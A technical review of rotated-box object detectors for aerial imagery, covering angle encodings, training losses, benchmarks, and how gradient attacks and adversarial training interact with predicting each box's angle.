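# Adversarial attacks on and robust training of oriented bounding-box detectors for aerial imagery

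## Rotated-box detection and adversarial attacks: the background

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Satellites, aircraft and drones take overhead images from roughly straight above, so the ships, planes and vehicles in them can point in any direction. Many detectors for these images predict oriented bounding boxes, also called rotated boxes. Each is a rectangle with a centre, width, height and angle, so it can fit tightly around an object at any heading. A horizontal bounding box, the usual kind for everyday photographs, has sides parallel to the image edges and therefore needs no angle.

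Adversarial attacks are deliberate changes to an image, or to the scene itself, that make a model fail. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, and much of the rest concerns detectors with horizontal boxes. Rotated-box detectors also predict each box's angle, which an attacker can disturb.

### Why moored ships need rotated boxes

When a long, narrow ship lies diagonally in an image, the horizontal box around it is large and mostly background. In *Learning a Rotation Invariant Detector with Rotatable Bounding Box*, Liu, Pan and Lei (2017) put the background at about 60% of the box for one ship near 45 degrees. For a ship seven times as long as it is wide, lying at 45 degrees, the figure works out geometrically to 78%. The extra background does the most harm when a second ship lies alongside, because the two boxes then cover nearly the same area.

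Detectors propose many boxes for each object, so they usually end with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicates. NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and ranges from 0 to 1. NMS identifies duplicates by overlap alone, so it treats overlapping boxes on neighbouring ships the same way as overlapping boxes on one ship.

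Two ships of that 1:7 shape, moored hull to hull at 45 degrees, have horizontal boxes with an IoU of 0.62, although their rotated boxes do not overlap. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) sets the NMS threshold for horizontal boxes at 0.3. At that setting, NMS removes one of the two ships' detections unless their centres are more than about two and a half ship-widths apart.

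Measurements also show this loss. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Ship Detection of Remote Sensing Images from Google Earth*, compared detectors on images of ports and open sea. A horizontal-box detector found 75.5% of the ships. Using rotated candidate boxes on the same kind of network raised that to 82.6%, and further changes to the network raised it to 88.2%. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, fell from 97.7% for the horizontal detector to 91.0% for the best rotated one. Yang and colleagues attributed the drop to roofs, container piles and docks with ship-like proportions, and to the scoring rule, which heavily penalizes small angle errors. Rotated boxes alone don't guarantee an improvement, since an earlier rotated design in the same comparison found only 68.8% of the ships.

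How much the angle helps depends on the object's shape. In the 2017 tests by Liu and colleagues, average precision on ships rose from 82.9 with horizontal boxes to 94.1 with rotated ones. On vehicles it rose from 87.6 to 89.1, and on aircraft, whose boxes are nearly square, from 98.6 to 99.3. In the comparisons in *A Novel CNN-based Method for Accurate Ship Detection* (2020), older rotated detectors still missed some narrow ships packed side by side and got the orientation of others wrong.

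### From image to boxes

Overhead images are often too large for a graphics card's memory. Ding and colleagues cut them into tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that overlap by 200 pixels. They run the detector on each tile, map the boxes back to the full image and apply NMS there.

How a tile is processed is easiest to follow in the detector from *Oriented R-CNN for Object Detection* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). Its backbone, a standard convolutional network, turns the pixels into grids of numerical features, and a feature pyramid arranges these at five scales so that both a car and a harbour appear at a workable size. Backbones have since grown much larger. *A Billion-scale Foundation Model for Remote Sensing Images* (Cha, Seo and Lee, 2023) tested sizes from 86 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that rotated detection improved with size.

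A small network then proposes candidate boxes. It starts with three horizontal reference boxes, called anchors, at every grid position. For each anchor, it predicts a score for whether any object is there and six offsets that turn the anchor into a tilted candidate. NMS with a loose threshold of 0.8 removes candidates that overlap heavily, and the 1,000 highest-scoring ones go on to the next stage.

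For each candidate box, the detector samples the features on a 7 by 7 grid tilted to match the box. A class head then gives a probability for each class and for background, while a box head corrects the position, size and angle. Finally, NMS runs separately for each class and deletes any box whose rotated IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds 0.1. Such a strict threshold works only because tight rotated boxes on neighbouring objects hardly overlap.

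This is a two-stage design, in which the detector first proposes regions and then classifies and refines them. A one-stage detector predicts classes and boxes directly at every grid position. For example, the 2017 ship detector of Liu and colleagues places 43,320 reference boxes on each image, at angles 30 degrees apart, and predicts a confidence and five offsets for each box. One-stage detectors are simpler and usually faster, but they take their features from an upright grid that fits tilted objects poorly, so many later ones add a refinement step.

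*Oriented Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images using Deep Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) surveys results on DOTA, the main benchmark. The basic rotated one-stage detector scores 68.8 and the basic two-stage detector 73.4. S2A-Net, a one-stage detector with refinement, scores 74.1. Oriented R-CNN scores 75.7, or 80.0 when trained and tested on images at several scales. By 2024, a successor to Oriented R-CNN with a transformer backbone had scored 82.2 in the multi-scale setting. The survey also covers detectors in the DETR family, which predict the whole set of objects at once and need no NMS, but these still trailed other detectors on rotated boxes.

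In some designs, a wrong angle can even cause the detector to discard the whole box. *Position Detection and Direction Prediction for Arbitrary-Oriented Ships* (2018) describes a version of NMS that discards a prediction when two boxes have an IoU between 0.3 and 0.7 and their angles differ by more than 15 degrees.

### The datasets

DOTA, DIOR-R, HRSC2016 and UCAS-AOD are four datasets with rotated labels that recur in this field. *DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset of the same name, which Ding and colleagues later enlarged. *Anchor-free Oriented Proposal Generator for Object Detection* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced DIOR-R, a relabelled version of the older DIOR dataset.

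| Dataset | Images | Labelled objects | Classes | Box labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA-v1.0 | 2,806 | 188,282 | 15 | rotated |
| DOTA-v1.5 | 2,806 | 402,089 | 16 | rotated |
| DOTA-v2.0 | 11,268 | 1,793,658 | 18 | rotated |
| DIOR | 23,463 | 190,288 | 20 | horizontal |
| DIOR-R | 23,463 | 192,518 | 20 | rotated |
| HRSC2016 | 1,061 | 2,976 | ships only | rotated |
| UCAS-AOD | 1,510 | 14,596 | 2 (aircraft, vehicles) | rotated |

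DIOR and DIOR-R contain the same images, but DIOR labels objects with horizontal boxes and DIOR-R with rotated ones. *ABBSPO* (2025) trains on DIOR's horizontal boxes and tests against DIOR-R's rotated ones, and *RingMoE* (2025) reports horizontal detection on DIOR and rotated detection on DIOR-R as separate tasks. A robustness result on DIOR therefore covers only horizontal boxes and doesn't measure how robust the predicted angle is.

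Published image counts differ. Wang and colleagues list 1,070 images for HRSC2016 and 2,420 for UCAS-AOD; the extra 910 in UCAS-AOD are probably background images with no labelled objects. The test sets range from 444 images in HRSC2016 to 11,738 in DIOR-R, so a score change of a point or two means less on HRSC2016.

DOTA's annotators marked the four corners of each object in clockwise order. For ships, planes and vehicles, the first corner normally indicates the head, so the labels record heading as well as tilt. A rectangle alone gives only the tilt, because it looks the same after a 180-degree turn. Liu and colleagues limited the angle to a 180-degree range for ships, because bow and stern are hard to tell apart from above, and used the full 360 degrees for vehicles and aircraft.

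### How a detection counts as correct

For rotated boxes the benchmarks use rotated IoU, which is the same ratio as before,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(A\cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A\cup B)},$$

except that the shared region can now be a polygon with up to eight sides. A detection is correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a set threshold. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold lets more detections through, which raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision condenses that trade-off for one class into a single number, roughly the mean precision over all levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over the classes. With an IoU threshold of 0.50 the result is mAP50, and with 0.75 it is mAP75. The DOTA scores above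 are mAP50.

Rotated IoU is very sensitive to angle when the object is long. Yang and colleagues give the example of a ship with a 1:7 aspect ratio. If the predicted box has the right centre and size but is 15 degrees off, the IoU is only 0.38 and the detection counts as a miss. For the same ship, an error of about 11 degrees lowers the IoU to 0.50, and an error of less than 5 degrees lowers it to 0.75. But the IoU of a square box never drops below about 0.71, no matter how far the box turns about its centre, so an angle error alone cannot make it fail at mAP50, though it can at mAP75. Any attack on the angle should therefore hurt ships and bridges far more than aircraft or storage tanks, and should show up more in mAP75 than in mAP50.

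### Perturbations, patches and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make the model fail. The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the most that any pixel value may rise or fall, here on a scale of 0 to 255.

The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack:

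$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\phi,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *xᵗ* the attacked image after *t* steps, *y* the correct answer, *φ* the network's weights and *L* the loss, which training reduces. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by a small step *α* in that direction. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel whose change falls outside *S*, the set of changes within epsilon. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size epsilon. Repeated steps help because the best direction changes along the way in a non-linear network, as *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) explains.

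Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs for each image ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers on two sets of small images, so the conjecture is more of a working assumption for a detector, whose loss has several parts.

An attacker can choose which of those parts to target. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) describes several options for general object detectors. One early method treats each proposed box as a classification problem and pushes it towards a wrong label. Another raises the training loss until the detector no longer finds the objects. It is also useful to lower the confidence that a box contains an object, since the detector discards boxes with low confidence.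 On a rotated-box detector, the attacker can also target the angle term of the loss.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model and uses its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on one model and tries it on another. White-box attacks are normally stronger. The best CIFAR10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks, so a defence tested only against transfer attacks can look considerably more robust than it is.

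An adversarial patch is a conspicuous pattern confined to a small area. An attacker can print it and put it on a roof or beside a vehicle, without access to the image file. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) traces the idea from stickers and printed patterns that fooled ground-level detectors to patches that camouflage objects from above, and describes overhead detection as a still relatively underexplored target.

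The main defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images that are generated afresh as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\phi,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change *δ* to each training image that makes the loss as large as possible, in practice using a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. The trained network is evaluated by its clean accuracy on unmodified images and its robust accuracy on attacked ones. Mądry and colleagues also found that resisting strong attacks takes a considerably larger network than classifying clean images does.

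### Two questions about rotated boxes

The angle output may add a weakness. Under mAP50, an attacker can make a detector miss a long ship by rotating the predicted box about 11 degrees, without hiding the ship or changing its class. However, a white-box attacker can often erase the detection outright, in which case the angle hardly matters. Whether the angle output adds a weakness therefore depends on whether attackers can corrupt it with a smaller perturbation budget than they need for the class and confidence scores, and perhaps also on how the detector encodes the angle.

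The formula for adversarial training applies unchanged to rotated-box detectors, but these detectors have an extra loss term, which the inner attack could concentrate on or neglect. There is little direct evidence on whether the training works for them, because much of the work on robust aerial detection uses horizontal boxes. *ARMOR* (2026), one of the most recent papers, defends YOLOv3, a horizontal-box detector, against patches on cars. It uses 843 frames from an aerial video of one side street, 63 of them for testing.

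## How the angle enters the box and the training loss

### The five-parameter box

Most rotated-box detectors write a box's centre, width, height and angle as five numbers, (x, y, w, h, θ). The network usually predicts how far the box departs from an anchor, whose values carry the subscript *a* below. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Precision Bounding Box for Rotated Object Detection via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the usual offsets:

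$$t_x=\frac{x-x_a}{w_a},\quad t_y=\frac{y-y_a}{h_a},\quad t_w=\ln\frac{w}{w_a},\quad t_h=\ln\frac{h}{h_a},\quad t_\theta=f(\theta-\theta_a)$$

The first four come unchanged from horizontal-box detectors. The function *f* can correct for the fact that angles repeat, but in the simplest case it does nothing and the fifth offset is just an angle in radians. Training computes the offsets for the predicted box (*p*) and the true box (*t*) and adds up a penalty on the differences, usually the Smooth L1 loss:

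$$L_{reg}=\sum_{k\in\{x,y,w,h,\theta\}}\ell(t_k^p-t_k^t),\qquad \ell(d)=\begin{cases}0.5\,d^2 & |d|<1\\ |d|-0.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The total loss adds a classification term to the regression term. Only anchors matched to a real object contribute to the regression term, so background regions have no angle loss.

PGD and adversarial training both need the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule it is a product,

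$$\nabla_I L=\frac{\partial L}{\partial o}\cdot\frac{\partial o}{\partial I},$$

where *I* is the image and *o* is whatever the network outputs to represent the angle. The second factor depends on the network's weights. The angle encoding determines the first, and this is how the choice of encoding can matter to an attacker.

With a plain angle output, the first factor equals the angle error up to 1 radian (57 degrees) and stays at plus or minus 1 beyond that. It doesn't depend on the object's shape, so a 10-degree error gives the same gradient for a long bridge as for a square storage tank, although it reduces the bridge's IoU far more. A PGD attack on the angle alone uses only the gradient's sign, so the gradient's overall size makes no difference. The size matters when the attacker raises the whole loss, because it then affects how much weight the angle gets relative to class, position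 and box size.

### Conventions and the boundary

A rectangle's tilt needs a range of 180 degrees at most, and a convention has to fix where the range starts and which side counts as the width. The toolbox in *MMRotate* (2022), which many papers in this field build on, supports three:

| Convention | Which side the angle belongs to | Range | What jumps at the end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | the side called the width | (0°, 90°] | angle by 90°, and width and height swap |
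| Long-edge, le90 | the long side | [-90°, 90°) | angle by 180° |
| Long-edge, le135 | the long side | [-45°, 135°) | angle by 180° |

Sources differ on the range of box angles in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. Older papers, including *Rethinking Rotated Object Detection with Gaussian Wasserstein Distance Loss* (2021), give it as [-90°, 0°), so an angle copied from one codebase to another can be wrong by 90 degrees.

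Suppose that a ship's true angle is 89 degrees under le90 and the detector predicts -89 degrees. The two boxes differ by 2 degrees in the image, but their angle values differ by 178. The Smooth L1 loss is 2.61, more than 4,000 times the 0.0006 for an ordinary 2-degree error. This jump is called the boundary discontinuity, and *RMK RetinaNet* (2026) attributes oscillating gradients and unstable training to such jumps.

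The gradient of the plain angle loss also points the wrong way, but only when the prediction and the truth lie on opposite sides of the boundary. If the prediction is -89 degrees and the truth is 89, training pushes the prediction up through 0, turning the box 178 degrees to correct an error of 2. An attacker who raises the loss pushes the prediction down instead, from -89 to -91. A box at -91 degrees is the same as a box at 89, so the attack wastes its first steps correcting the prediction.

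The OpenCV convention has another problem, which *Detecting Rotated Objects as Gaussian Distributions and Its 3-D Generalization* (2022) calls the exchangeability of edges. If a ship 70 pixels long and 10 wide rotates 2 degrees, from 1 degree on one side of horizontal to 1 degree on the other, its label under the older range changes from (70, 10, -1°) to (10, 70, -89°). The angle changes by 88 degrees and both size offsets change by ln 7, which adds up to a loss of about 3.9 for two nearly identical boxes. Long-edge conventions avoid this swap when one side is clearly longer than the other.

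The angle convention alone can change clean accuracy. In MMRotate's *Benchmark and Model Zoo*, switching from le90 to le135 raises mAP50 on DOTA from 68.4 to 69.8 for a rotated RetinaNet, a standard one-stage detector, and from 70.6 to 72.3 for a rotated ATSS detector. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so part of each gap could be chance.

### Squares and circles

A square looks the same after a quarter turn. Under a long-edge convention, an error of a pixel or two in a nearly square box can change which side is longer, and the angle then jumps by 90 degrees. The plain angle loss is then 1.07, even though the prediction fits the object almost perfectly. The OpenCV range covers only 90 degrees, so it gives a square a single angle.

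An object with a nearly square box can still have a heading. *GauCho* (Murrugarra-LLerena, Marques and Jung, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft, which often has a nearly square box but whose nose shows which way it points. A storage tank or roundabout is round, so any angle fits equally well and the label is arbitrary. To work around this, standard MMRotate settings turn the labels of tanks and roundabouts only by multiples of 90 degrees when rotating a training image to create a new example.

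The plain loss has a full-sized angle gradient for every storage tank, even though these angles are arbitrary, so an attacker may use part of the perturbation to rotate a box that would still count as correct at mAP50.

### Angles as classes

The circular smooth label (CSL), introduced in 2020, turns the angle into a classification problem. It divides the range into bins, by default one per degree in MMRotate, and trains the network to give each bin a score. With the default Gaussian window, the target for bin *k* is

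$$y_k=\exp\left(-\frac{d(k,\theta)^2}{2r^2}\right),$$

where *d* is the distance in degrees from the true angle, measured the short way round, and the radius *r* is 6. If the truth is 89 degrees, the bin at -89 has a target of 0.95, exactly like the bin at 87. The boundary is gone, but the ambiguity of squares remains. A later version, densely coded labels, addresses that too.

With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on each bin's score is its predicted probability minus its target, *pₖ* - *yₖ*. Focal loss, which detectors often use, reweights this gradient but works similarly. The final angle is the bin with the highest score. Picking the maximum has no useful gradient, so an attacker has to work on the scores. If a distant bin's score overtakes the correct bin's, the box jumps directly to the distant bin's angle.

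CSL's clean results are weak when boxes must be precise. *Phase-Shifting Coder* (Yu and Da, 2022) reports an mAP75 of 38.8 on the ships of HRSC2016 for a RetinaNet with CSL, against 59.6 for the same detector when it regresses the angle directly. Papers usually attribute this to rounding the angle to the nearest bin, which adds an error of at most half a degree with 1-degree bins and 2 degrees with the 4-degree bins that some models use. The smooth target probably also contributes, because it is 0.99 for a bin one degree off and so barely separates neighbouring bins.

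### Angles as phases

Yu and Da's own method keeps the angle continuous. Their phase-shifting coder (PSC) doubles the angle, so that half a turn of the box becomes a full cycle, and represents the result by three or more cosines:

$$\varphi=2\theta,\qquad x_n=\cos\left(\varphi+\frac{2\pi n}{N}\right),\quad n=1,\dots,N$$

The network predicts the *xₙ*, and an arctangent recovers the angle:

$$\varphi=-\arctan\frac{\sum_n x_n\sin(2\pi n/N)}{\sum_n x_n\cos(2\pi n/N)}$$

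With *N* = 3, the codes for 89 and -89 degrees differ by a total of 0.12, while the codes for two boxes at right angles differ by 3.5 to 4. The loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and true codes, and its default weight is one-fifth that of the classification loss.

A scaled sigmoid keeps each output between -1 and 1. The gradient at the sigmoid's input is plus or minus (1 - *xₙ*²)/2, which approaches zero as the output nears -1 or 1. The three cosines reach these limits at different angles, so some gradient always remains while the code is accurate. The gradient also points in the right direction at the angle boundary, because the codes on either side are close together.

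To handle squares, Yu and Da add a second set of cosines for 4θ, which repeats every quarter turn. This dual-frequency version (PSCD) takes the precise angle from the second set, and uses the first only to choose between two answers 90 degrees apart:

$$\varphi=\begin{cases}\varphi_2/2+\pi & \text{if }\cos(\varphi_1-\varphi_2/2)<0\\ \varphi_2/2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The choice makes no difference for a square, but for a ship, changing the sign of that cosine turns the box by 90 degrees. An attacker could target this sign change directly, although the angle loss doesn't treat it specially.

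The arctangent is also sensitive to small errors when its inputs are near zero. The codes determine a point (*C*, *S*) in a plane, and the point's direction from the origin gives the angle. If the point's distance from the origin is *ρ*, a small sideways shift *δ* turns the box by about *δ*/(2*ρ*) radians. When *ρ* shrinks to a tenth of its proper value, the same shift turns the box ten times as far. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Fourier Series Coder*, argue that this happens in practice because nothing in PSC's training keeps *ρ* constant. When they rotated an image through 360 degrees in one-degree steps, PSCD's predicted angles followed a rectangular object smoothly but jumped on a nearly square one. Some implementations set the angle to 0 whenever *ρ* is too small, which brings back a discontinuity and gives an attacker an easy way to make a tilted box horizontal.

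Their Fourier series coder (FSC) predicts the cosine and sine directly and adds a penalty whenever a pair leaves the unit circle:

$$(c_k,s_k)=(\cos 2k\theta,\ \sin 2k\theta),\qquad L_{circle}=\sum_k \ell\left(c_k^2+s_k^2-1\right)$$

The code loss has much the same gradient as in PSC, and the circle term adds a radial gradient with components proportional to *c* and *s*. When *ρ* is near 1, the tenfold amplification described above does not occur for any direction of attack on the codes.

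The evidence for the circle penalty is promising but not conclusive. On DOTA with RetinaNet, adding it to PSCD raised mAP75 from 41.2 to 46.0, slightly above the 45.0 of the two-frequency FSC. But the figures without the penalty are identical to those Yu and Da published after 12 epochs of training, while Wei and colleagues report training for 36, so longer training may account for part of the gain. Wei and colleagues also report that the mean angle error fell from 57 to 45 degrees. Random guesses would average 45 degrees if the error were measured as the smaller angle between the two orientations, so these figures probably include differences across the boundary or errors on objects without a clear angle.

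Wei and colleagues tested random noise in the codes, which is much milder than an adversarial perturbation. Under equal noise, their own formulas give PSC a lower angle variance (*σ*²/24) than FSC (*σ*²/16). FSC's claimed advantage depends on keeping *ρ* from shrinking. On the ship dataset HRSC2016, mAP75 fell from 58.5 with one frequency to 48.1 with two and 28.8 with four.

### Corners and midpoints

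Other detectors avoid predicting an angle at first. Gliding Vertex starts from the horizontal box around the object and, as Xie and colleagues describe it, learns four offsets that slide the box's corners into place. Each offset is a distance *sᵢ* along one side, which can be written as a fraction of that side's length, *αᵢ* = *sᵢ*/*w* or *sᵢ*/*h*.

Oriented R-CNN needs only two offsets, because opposite corners of a rectangle mirror each other. If (x, y, w, h) now stands for the enclosing horizontal box, its corners are

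$$\begin{aligned}v_1&=(x+\Delta\alpha,\;y-h/2), & v_2&=(x+w/2,\;y+\Delta\beta),\\ v_3&=(x-\Delta\alpha,\;y+h/2), & v_4&=(x-w/2,\;y-\Delta\beta).\end{aligned}$$

Δα measures how far the top corner lies from the middle of the top side, and Δβ measures how far the right corner lies from the middle of the right side. The first stage applies Smooth L1 loss to Δα/w and Δβ/h along with the usual four offsets.

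This encoding moves the discontinuity but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues note that corner encodings depend on the order of the corners, which can change suddenly. When the 70 by 10 ship turns from 1 degree on one side of horizontal to 1 degree on the other, its top corner switches from one end of the ship to the other. Δα/w jumps from about 0.5 to -0.5, and Δβ/h changes by 0.78. The resulting loss is 0.8, and for valid boxes it can't exceed 1 because both fractions lie between -0.5 and 0.5. The jump is therefore milder than with a plain angle.

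The gradient on each fraction equals its error, and the attacker moves corners instead of turning the box. Moving them unequally gives a parallelogram, which Oriented R-CNN turns into a rectangle with an angle by extending the shorter diagonal to match the longer one. Its second stage corrects that rectangle, so the attacker still has an angle to attack. The remaining correction is usually small, so the angle boundary matters less than for a detector that starts from a horizontal anchor.

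### Boxes as Gaussians

A further group of methods changes how the loss compares boxes. It turns each box into a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a blurred ellipse with the same centre, proportions and tilt:

$$\mu=(x,y)^\top,\qquad \Sigma=R\begin{pmatrix}w^2/4&0\\0&h^2/4\end{pmatrix}R^\top,$$

where *R* is the rotation matrix for θ. A half turn leaves Σ unchanged, and so does swapping the edges while turning the box by 90 degrees. Both kinds of jump therefore drop out of the loss.

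The Gaussian Wasserstein distance (GWD) measures how far one distribution must move to become the other:

$$D_w^2=\lVert\mu_p-\mu_t\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_p^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_p^{1/2})^{1/2}\right)$$

If centre and size are correct and only the angle is off by Δθ, this reduces to

$$D_w^2=\tfrac12\left[(w^2+h^2)-\sqrt{(w^2+h^2)^2-(w^2-h^2)^2\sin^2\Delta\theta}\right].$$

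The distance and its angle gradient are both 0 for a square and grow quadratically with the object's size, so a large ship contributes more to the gradient than a small one of the same shape.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KLD), which Yang and colleagues proposed as a loss in 2021, removes that dependence on size:

$$D_{kl}=\tfrac12(\mu_p-\mu_t)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}(\mu_p-\mu_t)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_t^{-1}\Sigma_p)+\tfrac12\ln\frac{|\Sigma_t|}{|\Sigma_p|}-1$$

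Take equal centres and sizes again, and let *r* be the aspect ratio, length over width. The first term and the logarithm are then zero. What remains is the trace:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_t^{-1}\Sigma_p)=\left(r^2+\frac1{r^2}\right)\sin^2\Delta\theta+2\cos^2\Delta\theta=2+\left(r-\frac1r\right)^2\sin^2\Delta\theta$$

Halving this and subtracting 1 gives

$$D_{kl}=\tfrac12\left(r-\frac1r\right)^2\sin^2\Delta\theta,\qquad \frac{\partial D_{kl}}{\partial\theta_p}=\tfrac12\left(r-\frac1r\right)^2\sin 2\Delta\theta.$$

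A 10-degree error adds 0.94 when *r* is 8, 0.034 when *r* is 2, and nothing for a square. Yang and colleagues omit the factor of one half from the gradient and give sin 2Δθ as its lower bound. That bound can't be right, because the gradient for a square is zero.

Detectors don't train on the raw divergence. In Yang and colleagues' tests on HRSC2016, it gave an accuracy of only 0.2%, because large errors overwhelmed training. Compressing it raised the figure to 85.3%:

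$$L=1-\frac{1}{1+\ln(1+D_{kl})}$$

The compression also changes the gradient. For a long ship with *r* = 8, the angle gradient of the compressed loss peaks at an error of about 5 degrees, is a third lower at 10 degrees, and is almost zero at 45. An attacker who raises the whole loss therefore gets a strong angle gradient for the first few degrees, after which the other loss terms dominate. At 10 degrees, the ship's angle gradient is still nearly six times that of an object with *r* = 2. The gradient also has the correct sign across the angle boundary, so if the true angle is 89 degrees and the predicted angle is -89, raising the loss turns the box away from the true angle.

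These losses do not fully remove the boundary problem, because most networks trained with them still output an angle, which is then converted to a Gaussian. Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues show that when the true angle is 89 degrees, the KLD loss has a second minimum at -90 degrees, almost as low as the one at 89. The two angles describe nearly the same box but are numerically far apart, so the network's output has to jump from one to the other as the object turns.

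Their remedy, GauCho, removes the angle from the output. The network predicts three numbers that determine Σ through a Cholesky decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose:

$$L_c=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha&0\\\gamma&\beta\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=L_cL_c^\top=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^2&\alpha\gamma\\\alpha\gamma&\beta^2+\gamma^2\end{pmatrix}$$

These numbers change smoothly as the box turns. On rotated copies of the HRSC2016 test images, GauCho reduced the mean angle error of FCOS, a one-stage anchor-free detector, from 1.36 to 1.11 degrees, compared with 1.14 for FCOS with PSC. The gains in accuracy were less consistent. On DOTA, GauCho helped FCOS under every Gaussian loss, but it lowered the mAP75 of the two-stage RoI Transformer trained with KLD from 47.5 to 43.8.

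GauCho passes the gradient of the Gaussian loss straight to α, β and γ, so an attacker changes size and tilt together. To get a rectangle back, the detector has to recover the angle from Σ. If Σ has diagonal entries *a* and *b* and off-diagonal entry *c*, then

$$(a-b,\;2c)=\frac{w^2-h^2}{4}\,(\cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta).$$

This is the same double-angle code that PSC and FSC use, except that *ρ* depends on how elongated the object is. A long ship has a large *ρ* and a stable angle. An aircraft with a nearly square box has a *ρ* close to 0, so a tiny change in Σ can rotate the decoded box by a large angle. Square boxes also provide no angle gradient in training, so the network learns little about their tilt. On UCAS-AOD, whose aircraft have nearly square boxes, an FCOS detector trained with KLD scored 90.2 at mAP50 but only 50.0 at mAP75.

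### Does the encoding matter on clean images?

Yu and Da retrained several versions of RetinaNet in one environment, all with rotated boxes. Their 2022 results give a fairer comparison than figures collected from separate papers:

| Angle encoding or loss | HRSC2016 mAP50 | HRSC2016 mAP75 | DOTA mAP50 | DOTA mAP75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain angle | 83.5 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 42.0 |
| CSL | 84.9 | 38.8 | 69.5 | 40.4 |
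| KLD | 85.9 | 58.8 | 70.2 | 37.9 |
| PSC | 85.7 | 61.3 | 69.8 | 40.4 |
| PSCD | 85.5 | 59.6 | 71.1 | 41.2 |

Every alternative beats the plain angle at mAP50, but the plain angle has the best mAP75 on DOTA despite its boundary problem. KLD does not improve mAP75 on ships here, whereas Yang and colleagues reported a rise from 48.4 to 72.4 for RetinaNet on the same dataset. The two groups used different image sizes and training schedules, which evidently matter at least as much as the loss. A robustness comparison between encodings would also need to change only the encoding.

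Recent detectors don't all use the same angle encoding. *ABBSPO*, which learns rotated boxes from horizontal labels, predicts its angle with PSC. *Fourier Angle Alignment for Oriented Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Oriented R-CNN framework and changes the features instead. Its modules estimate an object's direction from the frequency spectrum of its features and rotate the features to a standard direction before classification. The best version reached an mAP of 78.7 on DOTA-v1.0 at a single image scale. The estimated direction is the angle with the most spectral energy, and as with CSL, picking a maximum passes no useful gradient. An ordinary white-box gradient attack therefore doesn't account for how the pixels affect that choice, and could make the detector look more robust than it is.

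## Attacks on the predicted angle

An attacker can change a box's predicted angle without changing its class, position or size. The object's shape determines whether this causes a missed detection, because benchmarks count a box as correct if its rotated IoU reaches the threshold, and boxes of some shapes reach it at every angle.

### What an angle error costs

Take two boxes of length *L* and width *W* with the same centre, one turned by an angle *d* relative to the other, and let *t* = tan(*d*/2). The long sides of the turned box slice a right triangle off two opposite corners of the other box, and its short sides slice a smaller triangle off the other two corners. Subtracting the four triangles from the area *LW* leaves the overlap:

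$$I=LW-\tan d\left[\left(\frac{L-tW}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{W-tL}{2}\right)^2\right]\qquad\text{for } t\le \frac{W}{L}$$

The smaller triangles vanish when *t* reaches *W*/*L*. Beyond that point the overlap is a parallelogram:

$$I=\frac{W^2}{\sin d}\qquad\text{for } t> \frac{W}{L}$$

Both boxes have area *LW*, so the IoU is *I*/(2*LW* - *I*). For a ship eight times as long as it is wide, with *W* = 1 and an angle error of 10 degrees, the triangles remove 2.76 of the ship's area of 8. This leaves an overlap of 5.24 and an IoU of 5.24/10.76, or 0.49, so the detection falls just below the 0.5 threshold for mAP50.

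The table gives the angle error at which the IoU falls below each threshold. These figures are calculated for boxes with exactly the right centre and size, not measured on a detector.

| Length to width | Typical object | Falls below 0.50 at | Falls below 0.75 at | Lowest IoU at any angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | storage tank, many aircraft | never | 25.5° | 0.71 |
| 1.5:1 | some sports fields | never | 20.8° | 0.50 |
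| 2:1 | car | 47.4° | 16.0° | 0.33 |
| 3:1 | bus or lorry | 27.6° | 10.8° | 0.20 |
| 5:1 | short ship | 15.7° | 6.5° | 0.11 |
| 8:1 | long ship, bridge | 9.6° | 4.1° | 0.07 |

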